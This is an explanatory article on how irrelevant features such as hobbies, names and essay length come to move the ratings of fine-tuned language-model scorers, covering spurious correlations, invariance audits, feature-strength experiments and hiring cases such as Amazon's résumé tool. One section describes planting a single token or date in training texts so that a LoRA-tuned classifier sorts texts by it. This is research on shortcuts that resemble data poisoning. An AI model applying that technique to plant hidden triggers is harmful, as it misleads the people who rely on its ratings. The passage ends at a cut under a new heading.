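# Irrelevant features in fine-tuned language-model scorers: how details such as hobbies move a score, and how to detect it

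## What is a fine-tuned scorer, and when is a feature irrelevant?

A scorer is a model that takes a text and returns a rating or a yes/no decision. Employers use scorers to sort résumés, testing companies to grade essays, and AI developers to rank a chatbot's answers. Many newer scorers are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers can make a prompted scorer by giving a general-purpose model instructions, such as "rate this essay from 1 to 6 using the rubric below." They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on texts that people have already rated, to produce a fine-tuned scorer.

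Fine-tuning usually brings a scorer's ratings closer to those of its human raters, but the scorer can learn to match them in ways nobody intended. If applicants who mentioned sailing happened to get high ratings in the training examples, the scorer may learn to give points for sailing. An irrelevant feature is a property of the text, such as a hobby, that should not affect the rating, given what the rating should measure. It can be hard to decide which features are irrelevant.

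### How a language model becomes a scorer

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by training on a large body of text. As it processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations or hidden states, encode information about the text.

*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) classifies the ways of getting a rating from a language model. One way is to attach a numeric output layer, or head. The developer condenses the model's activations into a single vector h and computes the rating as w·h + b, where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, here usually the squared difference between the predicted and the human rating. Another way is to train the model to write the rating as text, for instance as the label token "4". The loss is then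 cross-entropy, −log p(rating | text), which falls as the model puts more probability on the correct label. When the right answer is 1.0, squared error is much smaller for a prediction of 0.9 than for one of 0.1, while cross-entropy treats both as wrong tokens.

Neither loss includes a term for the reasons behind a rating. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) describes a scorer made by fine-tuning Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, on 480 essays from the TOEFL English test. Each training example held the rubric, the essay question and the essay, and the target was the human score, such as 3.5, with no explanation. Anything in the essay that helped predict that score could lower the loss.

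Fine-tuning can work by training only a small number of added parameters, as in Gayed's scorer. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* as an alternative to retraining every parameter. The method freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A. If W is a square matrix with 12,288 rows, it has about 151 million entries, while B and A together have 49,152 at rank 2. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even at that size. B starts at zero, so the correction has no effect when training begins.

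Reward models, which developers use to train other language models, are also fine-tuned scorers, but they are trained on a different kind of example. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains that the training data are usually pairs of answers, labelled with the one a person preferred. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other.

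A prompted scorer follows written instructions, with no change to the model's weights. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 18 open-weight models the same rubric and 1,000 essays by American pupils. They measured agreement with human raters by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large misses count far more than small ones. The best open-weight model reached 0.604. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 on the first 50 essays, but the small sample leaves an uncertainty range of 0.588 to 0.853. Rangel and Davalos cite 0.745 between human raters on this dataset and 0.78 to 0.80 for fine-tuned models.

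Higher agreement with human raters is good only if the raters were responding to the right things. In the same essays, human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with a median of 0.42 for the prompted models. Unlike a prompted scorer, a fine-tuned scorer can learn the raters' particular habits from their scores. If the raters were partly rewarding length, copying that habit will be counted as an improvement.

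### One line on a résumé

In an invented example, an employer fine-tunes a scorer on past résumés and the ratings recruiters gave them. The résumés that contain the line "Captain, university sailing club" have higher ratings than the rest.

The hobby may merely co-occur with high ratings. Perhaps a recruiter who was generous to everyone rated most of the sailors' résumés. Next year's résumés could easily show no such pattern.

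A hobby may instead be a proxy, a feature that carries information about something else, such as sex or class. Sailing costs money, so if the recruiters favoured applicants from well-off families, the hobby predicts the ratings because it predicts family wealth. Sports that mostly men or mostly women play can be proxies for sex in the same way, and they stay on a résumé when an employer removes the name.

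Or the line may be somewhat relevant to the job. It plainly is for a post at a yacht insurer. For a post running a night shift, one could argue that a captain has had practice in organising people. These explanations could all be partly true at once, in which case the points a scorer gives for sailing reflect a mix of them.

The generous recruiter and the preference for wealth each produce a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the rating that holds in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. A shortcut is an irrelevant feature that the model has learned to use because it predicts the training ratings. A scorer may learn little of a spurious correlation in its training data, so finding the correlation there does not show whether the model depends on it.

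Developers normally check a scorer on held-out data, meaning rated texts kept out of training. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but it is poor at catching shortcuts. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses film reviews to show why. The name "Spielberg" expresses no opinion, but it goes with positive reviews because many of Steven Spielberg's films are well liked. If training and test reviews come from the same source, the name predicts approval in both, and a classifier that relies on it does well on the test. That classifier can then mistake negative reviews for positive ones when Spielberg makes a bad film.

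### Three standards of irrelevance

People who call a feature irrelevant may mean any of three things:

- **Measurement:** the feature is no part of what the rating should measure.
- **Cause:** changing the feature, and nothing else, would not change the outcome.
- **Stability:** the feature's link to the outcome fails in other populations, places or periods.

Statistics textbooks define a spurious correlation by cause. Machine-learning researchers mostly do not, as Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found when they went through 287 papers on the subject. Only 12 relied on causation. Failure to generalise to new data came up in 126 papers and lack of relevance to the task in 104. Another 80 objected to correlations that do social or ethical harm, and 53 to correlations that a human would not use. (A paper could fall under several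 headings.)

The standards often agree, so they are easily mistaken for one idea. They disagree in the sailing example if the ratings are performance reviews by managers who sail and favor employees who also sail. Sailing is not part of the job, so it is irrelevant by the measurement standard. It is relevant by the causal standard, because the same employee would have received a lower review without the hobby. It is irrelevant by the stability standard, because the link would disappear at a firm whose managers play chess instead.

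The disagreement can also run the other way, when a feature predicts an outcome without affecting it. Bell and Wang point out that bright nights and large tides go together because the phase of the moon drives both. Lighting up the beach would not move the water, but the brightness of the night predicts the tide fairly well. Essay length may be a similar case. Nobody sets out to measure word count, and padding an essay does not improve its argument. But Rangel and Davalos found that length correlated with human scores on all seven essay questions in their sample, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.80. The writers were all American pupils in grades 6 to 10, so the pattern may not hold for other populations.

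For scorers that rate people, the first test of a feature has to be whether it bears on what the rating should measure. A test of cause alone would admit the sailing managers' favouritism, and a test of stability alone would admit any prejudice that is widespread enough. Bell and Wang give an example from the filtering of abusive comments. Online abuse does target minority groups, so a mention of such a group stably predicts abuse, and a filter that uses it will flag innocent comments by and about those groups. Evidence on cause and stability still helps show what a feature is doing. Putting measurement first requires somebody to state what the rating should measure, and reasonable people will differ about the night-shift captain.

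### Is every correlation with a single word suspect?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) comes close to identifying suspect features from the training data alone. It argues that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should carry information about the label. If the label is yes/no and both answers are equally common, p(yes | feature) should be 0.5 for every word. The paper treats any departure from 0.5 as spurious, even for "amazing" in a film review, because meaning depends on how words combine, and a competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or used sarcastically.

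Real datasets fall well short of this ideal. Gardner and colleagues imagine someone who collects a balanced dataset but discards a fraction r of the negative examples that contain "amazing". The share of positive labels among the remaining "amazing" examples is then 1/(2 − r), or two thirds when r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect. With a cutoff of two standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times is flagged once 60% of its labels match, and a word that occurs 10,000 times is flagged at 51%.

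They applied a stricter version of this test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of ordinary words failed. They then fed single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model gave a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly statistically associated with that label than for the words least associated with it. The researchers concede that one-word inputs are unnatural, so this is only a rough sign of what the model does with full sentences.

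Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this treats two properties as one. A feature is informative if knowing it helps to predict the label. The label is invariant to the feature if changing the feature doesn't change the label. Eisenstein uses a toy example of restaurant reviews to show that neither property determines the other.

Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of pizza reviews are positive. The word "pizza" then helps predict a positive review, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review positive, so this is a classic spurious correlation. Now suppose that half of positive reviews say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half of negative reviews say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" then appears equally often in positive and negative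 reviews, so it has no predictive value on its own, yet swapping it for "disappointing" always reverses the review's meaning. Whether a feature correlates with the label therefore doesn't settle whether it is irrelevant. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no useful definition without knowledge of the subject.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) raise a related objection in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*. Removing a director's name from a review loses nothing needed to label it. The word "not" rarely determines a label by itself, but it is often necessary for determining the label. A model should ignore the name but must use the negation, so a rule against relying on either will damage the model.

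The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to classify reviews would do well to use the word "amazing", but they worry about tests of whether machines understand language. A résumé scorer is built for practical use, so if a job requires German, it should respond to "fluent in German", however strongly that phrase correlates with high ratings. Eisenstein's distinction suits scorers better, though Gardner's test is still an easy way to list features for a person to review.

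### Invariance and the size of an effect

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the requirement on the label into one on the model. Let Z be something that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f returns the same output whichever value Z takes:

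f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A counterfactual pair is two texts that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the feature being tested. The definition requires that the two texts in every such pair get the same score.

Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of Z to the analyst, and the choice matters. If Z is the sailing line, X(z′) is the same résumé without that line. If Z is the applicant's social class, X(z′) might have a different school, different summer jobs and different hobbies. A scorer could ignore sailing and still give scores that vary with class because it responds to the name of the school.

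Ordinary records cannot confirm invariance, because each applicant submitted only one version of the résumé. However, Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that an invariant scorer must show in such records. Depending on how the data arose, its scores should be independent of Z either across all texts or among texts with the same true label. A scorer can show the right pattern and still fail on individual pairs. Invariance also does not guarantee quality, since a scorer that gives everybody a 3 is perfectly invariant. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes sensitivity tests alongside invariance tests. Sensitivity tests make a small change that should alter the label and check that the prediction changes accordingly.

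Few real scorers are perfectly invariant to anything, so it helps to have a size as well as a yes or no. Write s(x) for the score of text x. The effect of a feature H is

effect of H = average over texts x of [ s(x with H) − s(x without H) ].

If adding the sailing line raises the scores of two résumés by 0.4 points and leaves two others unchanged, the average effect is 0.2 points. For a scorer that returns yes or no, the natural measure is the number of discordant pairs, the counterfactual pairs on which the decision changes. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If a hobby adds half a point to men's résumés and subtracts half a point from women's, its average effect is zero in an evenly mixed pile, although the scorer violates invariance on every pair.

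Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, apply the same quantity to reward models under its usual name in statistics, the average treatment effect. They contrast it with a simpler calculation, the average score of texts that have the feature minus the average score of those that lack it. That difference also reflects everything else that differs between the two groups. If sailors tend to have better degrees, for example, it can be large even when the scorer ignores sailing. Reber and colleagues add that the effect of removing a feature from texts that have it can differ from the effect of adding it to texts that lack it, so any reported result should specify which texts were used.

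The effect measures how much the scorer depends on H, not whether it should. An extra 0.2 points for sailing could be a fluke of the training data, a preference for wealth, or a sensible credit at a yacht insurer. Computing the effect requires only black-box access, which is the ability to submit texts and read the scores. An audit that relies on this access alone is called an output-based audit. A white-box audit also uses the model's weights, activations or gradients. Gradients give the rate at which the score would change with a small change in any number inside the model.

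## How does a hobby come to move a score?

A hobby usually comes to move a fine-tuned scorer's ratings because it predicts the ratings in the training data and the model learns to rely on it. Nobody has to intend either. A model can also bring associations with a hobby from its pretraining, and this is the only way a hobby can move a prompted scorer's ratings.

### Where the correlation comes from

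The simplest cause is that the raters like the hobby. In *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, the sociologists Rivera and Tilcsik (2016) tested American law firms for a similar preference. They sent applications from fictitious candidates to 316 offices in 14 cities and varied the signs of social class on the résumés. According to ABA Journal's *Like polo and sailing?*, candidates from elite backgrounds belonged to a sailing team and listed interests in polo and classical music, while their counterparts ran track and listed pick-up soccer and country music. The résumés also differed in two other lines. The counterparts' athletic award was for athletes on financial aid, and they had mentored first-generation college students, while the elite candidates had mentored first-year law students.

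The 316 applications brought 22 invitations to interview. Higher-class men received 13 and lower-class men 1, while higher-class women received 3 and lower-class women 5. If the four groups were equal in size, at 79 applications each, the callback rates were about 16%, 1%, 4% and 6%. The gap between the two groups of men is unlikely to be luck, but the two-invitation gap between the women could easily be. Because all five lines changed together, we can't tell from these numbers how much polo alone mattered.

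An employer could well use decisions like these to train a scorer, although this experiment did not involve a language model. About a quarter of the applicants would then account for 59% of the positive examples. The scorer could lower its loss by raising scores for sailing and polo on men's résumés and raising them little or not at all on women's.

Even with fair raters, a scorer can learn to favor a hobby if its training pool is skewed. Suppose a firm uses the résumés of its present staff as good examples and those of other applicants as poor ones. The good examples will then reflect whatever got people hired in the past. Rivera spent nine months observing recruitment events and hiring meetings and interviewing people at banks, law firms and consultancies. According to NYU Law, the research suggests that many such jobs go disproportionately to upper-class candidates from prestigious universities.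 At a firm like that, sailing will probably be more common among the staff than among the applicants, and a scorer can learn this even if nobody who did the hiring read the line about hobbies. Some reported hiring systems learned from past hires in a similar way.

Selection can also make a scorer penalize a hobby. Suppose rowing has nothing to do with competence, and a firm hires everyone who interviews well plus everyone who rows. Half of all applicants are competent, and the interview is right 80% of the time. The non-rowers on the staff all interviewed well, so 80% of them are competent. The rowers were hired however they interviewed, so only 50% of them are competent. The résumés show who rows but not who interviewed well, so a scorer fine-tuned on the staff's résumés and performance reviews will learn to deduct points for rowing.

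A hobby and a good rating may also share a cause. Family money can pay for a boat and for living expenses during an unpaid internship. Self-discipline might help someone get to early rowing practice and finish a hard degree. Essay length may correlate with essay scores for a similar reason, if stronger writers find more to say. Résumés contain many details like these, partly because students with little work experience often hear that extracurricular activities show initiative and leadership, as an article from the USC Schaeffer Center points out.

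In a small dataset, some features also correlate with the rating by chance. If half of 480 résumés (the number of essays in Gayed's training set) have high ratings and half have low ones, a hobby that appears on six résumés has about a 3% chance of appearing only on high-rated ones or only on low-rated ones. If 200 hobbies, towns, employers and phrases each appear six times, about six of them will predict the rating perfectly by chance.

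Training on more résumés would remove these accidental correlations, but not the bias that comes from the raters' tastes or the make-up of the staff. A larger sample of the same kind contains the same bias and gives the model more examples to learn it from.

### A worked example: rowing

Suppose half of the applicants for a job are competent. Apart from hobbies, the résumé (degrees, past jobs and so on) looks good for 80% of competent applicants and 20% of the others. Suppose also that 30% of competent applicants row, compared with 10% of the others. Rowing doesn't help with the job, and among equally competent applicants, rowers are as likely as non-rowers to have a résumé that looks good apart from hobbies.

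The best possible scorer would report the probability that an applicant is competent, on a scale from 0 to 100. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. Before anyone reads the résumé, the odds of competence are 1 to 1. Good evidence multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and weak evidence divides them by 4. Rowing multiplies them by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and not rowing multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. An applicant with good evidence who rows therefore has odds of 12 to 1, which is a probability of 12/13 and a score of 92.3.

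| Evidence | Rows? | Applicants per 1,000 | Competent among them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 130 | 120 | 92.3 |
| Good | No | 370 | 280 | 75.7 |
| Weak | Yes | 70 | 30 | 42.9 |
| Weak | No | 430 | 70 | 16.3 |

Rowing adds about 17 points to the score of an applicant with good evidence and 27 to that of an applicant with weak evidence. A scorer unaffected by rowing would give 80 to everyone with good evidence and 20 to everyone else.

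Training favours the scorer that uses rowing because its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.153 against 0.160 for the scorer that ignores rowing (with probabilities from 0 to 1). Fine-tuning lowers the loss wherever it can, even when the reduction is small.

Suppose the employer passes everyone who scores above 50. Both scorers pass the same 500 people, the ones with good evidence. Of these, 400 are competent, and of the 500 who fail, 400 are not competent, so both scorers have an accuracy of 80%. A developer therefore can't tell from held-out accuracy whether a scorer uses the hobby. The scorer that uses rowing would have a lower squared error on held-out data, but that would look like a reason to prefer it.

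A popular employer might set the cut-off at 80 instead. Only applicants who have good evidence and also row would then pass, which is 13% of the total. Among competent applicants, 120 of the 150 rowers would pass and none of the 350 non-rowers would.

Using rowing does help the employer hire more competent people. The scorer that ignores rowing can't separate the 500 applicants with good evidence, so the employer would have to choose 130 of them some other way. A random draw would yield about 104 competent people, compared with 120 from the scorer that uses rowing, and about 34 rowers instead of 130. Accuracy figures can't settle whether about 16 extra competent hires justify shutting out every non-rower, because that depends on what is fair and what the score should measure.

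The gain depends on the correlation lasting. Suppose that next year 20% of both competent and other applicants row, perhaps because a careers website has recommended it. The old scorer still gives 92.3 to a rower with good evidence, but only 80% of such applicants are now competent, the same as among non-rowers with good evidence. At a cut-off of 80, the scorer chooses among applicants with good evidence by a hobby that no longer predicts competence. At a cut-off of 50, its accuracy is still 80%, so a test on new applicants would not reveal the problem.

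The results depend heavily on two of the assumptions. Rowing never changes a decision at a cutoff of 50 because it is weaker evidence than the rest of the résumé. It multiplies the odds by 3, while good evidence multiplies them by 4. If half of the competent applicants rowed, rowing would multiply the odds by 5, and a rower with weak evidence would score 55.6 and pass.

The other assumption is that rowing adds information that the rest of the résumé lacks. Suppose instead that people with good résumés tend to row, whether or not they are competent. Rowers would still be competent more often than other applicants, but the hobby would add no information about competence to the rest of the résumé, and the best predictor would ignore it. A real model may not use the rest of the résumé that well. If it misjudges a complicated work history, an easily recognised word such as "rowing" can make up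 for part of what it missed, and the model then gives the hobby points that the best predictor would not.

### Which of two equally good predictors does the model learn?

Suppose that in the training data, all the competent applicants row and none of the others do. A scorer could then match the ratings perfectly by basing its scores on competence, rowing, or a mix of the two. All of these fit the ratings equally well, so what the scorer uses depends on which feature the model learns more easily.

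In a large 2026 experiment on this question, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, as a yes/no scorer that sorts passages into two categories. In one case, every training passage was either Spanish code or English prose. They then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features point to different answers. The model sorted these passages by language and ignored whether they were code or prose.

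They repeated this with 37 features, each with two values, such as formal or casual, true or false, and with or without a planted word. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could form a usable set of passages. Each pair gave two contests, because either value of one feature could go with either value of the other, for a total of 1,326. Other language models wrote most of the passages and checked their labels.

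The researchers measured the outcome of a contest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model gives to one answer over the other. A log-odds of 0 means that the model is undecided, and 5 means that it is more than 99% sure. They averaged this figure over the two kinds of conflicting passage to get d(A, B), the margin by which feature A beats feature B. They then gave every feature a single number s, its strength, chosen so that

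d(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Chess ratings work similarly. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. To test the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from all the others and predicted the missing result. For fine-tuning, the predictions explained 74% of the variation in the margins (R² = 0.74) and were right about the winner in 92.4% of pairs. The feature a model falls back on therefore seems fairly predictable, at least for features like these.

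The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters throughout. Both are obvious in every sentence. Lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and harmful advice were among the weakest. To recognise a lie, a model has to compare the text with its stored knowledge, and lying was still weaker than a first-person voice even when every sentence was an outrageous falsehood.

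A hobby is a single, easily recognised line in a long document, unlike leetspeak or lying. Its nearest equivalents in the experiment are marks inserted once, such as the word "walnut". Many of these were much stronger in fine-tuning than their small effect on the model's average activations would suggest. A reader has to judge competence from many parts of a résumé, so it would be reasonable to expect a hobby to have more influence than competence in a direct comparison, but nobody appears to have tested this.

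When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of the training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage. Retraining on the same data for such a pair sometimes changed which feature the model learned. Two employers with identical data could therefore end up with scorers that depend on different features.

Which values occurred together could also affect which feature the model learned. It learned mood when confident, happy passages were contrasted with hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones were happy.

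Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped. One instruction told the model to classify each passage by how many specific figures it used and to ignore everything else about the text. Compared with a neutral prompt, such instructions moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where that feature had been losing. Naming a feature sometimes reduced its influence, especially for some of the strongest features, which had little room to gain. With a 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked even for lying. This is encouraging for scorers such as Gayed's, whose training examples included the rubric, but a rubric that names "leadership" may not make clear whether captaining a rowing crew counts.

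Real training data also contain cases that separate the two features. In the rowing example, the evidence and the hobby point in opposite directions for 440 of every 1,000 applicants. When the researchers added passages of this kind, labelled by the weaker feature, the effect depended on the number added rather than on their share of the training set. If a hobby appears on only ten résumés, the training set may contain almost no such cases, however large it is.

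The researchers acknowledged that an automated AI system ran most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. They thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was right at around 80%. They worried most about the process that generated the passages. Some of their checks support the results. The ranking of features was similar in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning, and the highest-ranked features were largely the same when they trained a numeric output like a reward model's. The broad pattern seems more reliable than any single feature's place in the ranking.

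### A single word can be enough

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, studied how small a shortcut can be. They inserted stray tokens into training texts and fine-tuned classifiers on them with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. In the most extreme test, every training text of one class contained a single date at a random position, and no text of the other class did. They then inserted such a date into all 25,000 test texts, regardless of their true class. An ordinary model had split these texts 14,003 to 10,997. The model trained with the date in the first class assigned 24,686 of them (98.7%) to that class, while training with the date in the second class sent 98% to the second.

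The date separated the two classes perfectly in the training data, so relying on it never gave a wrong answer there. Few hobbies are that reliable. In the rowing example, a quarter of the rowers are not competent.

In a milder test, closer to real data, Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted the token into only half of the texts, so the model still needed the content to classify the rest. They used film reviews and a very small classifier, with 22 million parameters. As the rank of the LoRA correction went up, which gives training more parameters to work with, accuracy on clean reviews stayed mostly flat while accuracy on reviews with the planted token rose sharply. The model had learned to use the token as well as the content of the reviews, and a developer who tested only on clean reviews would have seen nothing wrong. The paper's abstract describes LoRA as focusing "exclusively" on the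 token, which fits the first test much better than this one.

The effect of rank reversed when the planted tokens made up a larger share, 10%, of each affected text. For the same small model, the gap between accuracy with and without the tokens was 20.1 percentage points at rank 1 and 7.0 at rank 64. The researchers think a larger correction has room to learn the content of the reviews as well as the shortcut. A developer can't count on either a low or a high rank as a safeguard.

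A larger model is not clearly safer either. The gap on film reviews was under one point for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 12.3 points for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. A small gap does not show that a model ignores the token, because the tokens in this test appeared only on texts of the class they indicated and so could only help. A model that already classifies nearly every clean review correctly could depend heavily on the token and still show a gap of one point. Putting the token on texts of the wrong class, as in the test with the dates, is a much better way to detect this dependence.

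Training for longer reduced the gap but did not close it. Between 500 and 30,000 steps, the gap fell from 20.1 points to 5.3 at rank 1, and from 7.0 to 4.3 at rank 64.

The kind of token made little difference. Dates, country names and fragments of web-page code all worked, whether at the beginning, middle or end of a text. There is no obvious reason why the name of a sport should be harder to learn. LoRA is probably not the cause, since single planted marks were also unexpectedly strong in the experiment on feature strength, which updated all of the model's weights.

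### When a correlation does little harm

Spurious correlations in training data don't always do visible damage. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways of training on the same data, with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The models in the study write answers and are not scorers, so the results bear on scorers only indirectly.

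They trained models with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers, with the same cross-entropy loss used to train a scorer that writes its rating as text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, much as reward-model training raises the preferred answer's score. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. They tested 162 trained models, covering three Llama models, nine kinds of flawed data, three methods and two levels of contamination.

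The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three Llama models, for four of the nine patterns. In each cell, the first figure is for 10% contamination and the second for 90%.

| Pattern in the training data | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Arithmetic: good solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
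| Questions about a document: the answer is never near the start | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a document: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

The irrelevant date and the irrelevant words, which are the patterns most like a hobby, barely changed accuracy under any method. Accuracy collapsed when nearly all of the training examples taught the model to reply "no answer", which is closer to teaching the wrong task than to teaching a shortcut. SFT, which copies its examples most directly, lost the most accuracy. SFT also lost about 12 points when the answers always came later in the document, while DPO and KTO hardly changed.

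No method was safest in every case. DPO and KTO did better than SFT at arithmetic at both levels of contamination. They did worse on questions about documents, except when 90% of the training examples taught the model to reply "no answer". On arithmetic problems whose training answers all fell between 1 and 5, SFT's score rose from 53.8% to 64.3% as contamination increased. Two of the nine patterns are uninformative because most models scored close to zero on them at both levels.

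The steady figures for dates and common words are less reassuring than they look, because Shuieh and colleagues measured how many answers were correct, not how many contained an unrequested date. An unnecessary date need not make an answer wrong, so a model could learn to put one in every reply without scoring any lower.

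## Where has this been found in systems that rate people?

The best-known cases come from hiring. Journalists have reported on résumé screeners that added or subtracted points for details such as a women's chess club, lacrosse or softball. No company has published these models or their training data, so the only evidence is what insiders and outside examiners told reporters. A 2026 experiment in Singapore is much easier to check, but it used prompted rather than fine-tuned scorers and changed hobbies together with other details.

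### Amazon's résumé tool

In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Five people familiar with the project described it anonymously. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the programs were not rating men and women alike for software jobs and other technical posts. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

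The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. These were trained scorers, but they predate today's fine-tuned language models. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as the ability to write code in various languages. One person said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Training on terms could plausibly produce this result, because a skill that everybody lists can't separate good applicants from bad ones, so the scores have to depend on other differences between résumés.

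Dastin traces the bias to the training data, résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. A shortage of women among applicants does not by itself make the word "women's" a predictor of rejection. If 900 men and 100 women apply to a firm and it hires a tenth of each, the new staff are 90% male, but women and men have the same chance of being hired. Penalising the word would therefore not help a model trained to tell hires from rejected applicants. It would help if the firm had hired a smaller share of the women than of the men. A penalty could also arise if the models scored résumés by their resemblance to most past ones, because words that women use would then be unusual. Dastin does not report which rating or decision the models learned to predict, so the mechanism remains a guess.

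The evidence for the bias is fairly good by the standards of anonymous reporting, because it came from several insiders and includes particular words that affected scores. Amazon declined to discuss the technical problems. It said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody outside the company knows how large the penalty for "women's" was. It could have been a tenth of a star or two whole stars.

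Besides being biased against women, the tool often recommended unqualified people. The insiders said its results were almost random when Amazon shut the project down. The company had edited the programs to ignore the terms it knew about, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

The hobby line mattered because it contained a word that revealed the applicant's sex. The chess itself seems to be incidental, since nothing in the report suggests that a plain "chess club captain" lost points.

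### Jared, lacrosse and softball

In a story dating from 2018, a résumé screener favoured applicants who were named Jared and had played lacrosse in high school. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who teaches at New York University, tells it on *AI + Hiring*, a podcast from the law firm Orrick. She spoke to the employment lawyer who examined the screener and found the two features. The vendor and the employer remain anonymous, and Schellmann says that the lawyers who do this work have signed non-disclosure agreements.

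According to the podcast, an employer using such a screener usually picks perhaps 50 or 100 successful employees. The software looks for what their résumés have in common and compares new applicants with them. Schellmann's explanation is that a few Jareds happened to be among the successful employees, which is likely enough with so small a sample.

OnLabor, a blog about labour law, retells the story as one about class and race, in which the screener selected for affluent white applicants. Both explanations could be right, with the name a coincidence and lacrosse a proxy for an expensive school. Someone with access to the screener could have investigated by checking whether it also rewarded skiing or private schools. In Schellmann's version, the screener based its predictions on these two features, while in OnLabor's they were the two most predictive features, so it may have used many others.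 Without a document to consult, we can't tell which version is accurate.

In Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI that control your next job* (2024), Schellmann describes a résumé screener that added a few points for the word "baseball" and deducted some for "softball". An employment lawyer found this, but Schellmann names neither the lawyer nor the vendor. Without the scoring scale, we can't tell how large the effect was. Schellmann suggests that the tool may have learned this preference from the résumés of a mostly male staff.

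The evidence here is as thin as it is for lacrosse, but the finding would be more telling if accurate. Playing lacrosse might conceivably indicate teamwork, but baseball and softball are so similar that it is hard to think of a job-related reason to reward one and penalise the other. The obvious difference is that American schools mostly offer baseball to boys and softball to girls.

In an interview with Quartz, Schellmann reports that John Scott of the consultancy APTMetrics looked at five résumé screeners and found problems in all of them. Ken Willner, a former employment lawyer, found problematic variables in about a quarter of the screeners he examined, including the word "Africa" in one. Another evaluator found that a screener used the name Thomas. Publishers Weekly's review of Schellmann's book, *The Algorithm*, mentions a tool that predicted success for people called Thomas or Elsie.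 These proportions don't show how common the problem is across the industry, because the examiners saw only tools that a client had asked them to check. But according to Willner, the vendors had never found the bias themselves, and it was discovered only when a customer brought in an outsider.

The law probably affects which cases come to light. Schellmann points out in the podcast that an American employer could hire only fans of the Mets, a baseball team, as long as this did not discriminate by race or sex. An employment lawyer therefore has much more reason to notice how a screener treats softball, which can indicate a candidate's sex, than to notice that it favors birdwatchers.

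### An experiment with 4,100 résumés

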